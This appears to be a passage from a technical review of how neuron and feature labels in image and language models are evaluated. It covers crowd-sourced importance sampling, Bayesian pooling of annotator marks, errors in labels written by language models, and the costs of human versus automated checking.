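People can judge a label properly if they also see inputs that do not strongly activate the neuron, but this can be expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that having three workers mark every image in a standard test set would cost about $600 for a single label. Using a small random sample of images would be cheaper, but the sample may contain no examples of a rare concept.

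They worked on image networks and chose the images by importance sampling. The probability of choosing image *i* is roughly

*q*ᵢ ∝ |*ā*ᵢ · *c̄*ᵢ|

where *ā*ᵢ is the neuron's activation on the image and *c̄*ᵢ is an estimate of how well the label fits it, each measured from its average in standard deviations. The estimate comes from SigLIP, a cheap model that compares images with text. The product is largest for images that both fit the label and activate the neuron. It is also fairly large when only one of these is true, so workers see many of the images on which the label may be wrong. To correct for the uneven sampling, an image that was 30 times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling gets a thirtieth of the weight. This method estimated the correlation about as accurately as uniform sampling did at 30 times the cost.

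Workers also made mistakes on about 13 per cent of images, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 50 of 50,000 images fit a label, a worker with this error rate would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the marks with an initial estimate of the probability that the label fits. If the initial estimate is 1 per cent, one positive mark raises it to only 6 per cent, two to 31 per cent and three to 75 per cent. Taking the initial estimates from SigLIP cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five.

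With both methods, the team tested 1,000 neuron-label pairs for $720, instead of an estimated $108,000. The best labels came from a method that chooses from a fixed list of concepts but fits the whole range of a neuron's activations. Two methods based on language models could write more detailed labels but did no better than simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the language models used only the images that activated each neuron most, which made their labels too specific.

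SigLIP influences both the choice of images and the final ratings in the $720 study, so the results do not reflect human judgement alone. For one network, a method called DnD ranked fourth out of five when SigLIP did all the scoring, third when the team combined SigLIP's estimates with the workers' marks, and second when they pooled the marks without those estimates. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty, but they are what one would expect if SigLIP's estimates pull the results towards its own ranking. The formula is not specific to images, so a language model could supply the initial estimates for text, but the study did not try this.

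### Which errors more readers or better models can fix

People see patterns in noise, and they often disagree about them. In the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators reported a pattern about a third of the time when they read a set of random sentences. If two annotators made this mistake independently, both would report a pattern in about 11 per cent of sets. Both did so in 14 per cent, so most false patterns seem to be reported by only one reader. Requiring two readers to agree removes more than half of the false patterns. Requiring three might leave them in only about 4 per cent of sets, though 29 sets is a small sample.

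More annotators would not have removed the main illusion in that study, because the top sentences for random directions did resemble each other. Annotators could all agree on the pattern and still be wrong to conclude that BERT uses the direction to detect it. To avoid that mistake, researchers need a control or another corpus. Pooling ratings also cannot supply knowledge that all the raters lack, so crowd workers may favour simple labels over correct ones that require expertise.

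A parser misses patterns that are not phrases, such as "would not", and a program that can only reuse phrases from the text cannot label an implied tone, such as complaint. A more accurate parser would correct mistakes like the one in "zebra browsing", but handling the other cases requires a larger vocabulary of labels, which language models have.

Language models often write labels that are too broad. GPT-4 labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities", but Huang and colleagues found the neuron was active on "themselves" in one sentence and inactive on "herself" in another. A neuron labelled "color-related words" was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". Three years later, *SAEExplainer* (2026) still describes overgeneralized and hallucinated labels as widespread.

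This is compatible with the image study's finding that labels were too specific, because a label can be too broad and too narrow at once, like the GPT-4 labels that missed half of the text that activated their neurons and also fitted text that did not. Both errors can occur when a model is given only the strongest activations, because it then has no examples of the weaker activations that the label should include or the similar text that it should exclude.

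Better models can reduce some of these errors. SASC recovered more correct labels with more capable language models, and a stronger model should also misread fewer contexts and write less vague explanations. But no model can work out from five sentences about tea and coffee whether a neuron is also active on "beer". OpenAI's human contractors also scored low, which suggests that reading skill was not the only problem. New evidence from possible counterexamples helped GPT-4.

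Using several models as judges may help less than using several people, because models may share mistakes that averaging their answers will not remove. In the odd-one-out task of Paulo and Belrose, the success rates of Claude and QwQ 32B, another strong model, correlated at 0.91 with each other, and at 0.84 and 0.78 respectively with the human rates. Part of this gap is noise, because people saw far fewer examples per feature.

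### Sharing the work

Writing labels automatically has become cheap, and checking them now costs more. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $5 to label 540 features and $45 to score the labels automatically, or roughly 8 cents per feature for scoring. The crowd workers in the image study cost 72 cents per label. At that rate, checking one label for each neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $220,000, even if text were as quick to judge as images. People therefore can't realistically check every neuron, but they can check a random sample to find out how far to trust the automatic scores.

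Oikarinen and colleagues suggest a way to combine human judgement and automation. People would read text that activates the neuron and mark whether it fits the label, which measures recall. A language model would write new text that fits the label, and the share of it that activates the neuron would measure precision. An F1 score could combine the two results. People and the model would each do a task they are fairly good at, and the precision would depend on measured activations instead of anyone's opinion of the label. Someone would still have to check that the generated text fits the label, as Huang and colleagues did by hand.
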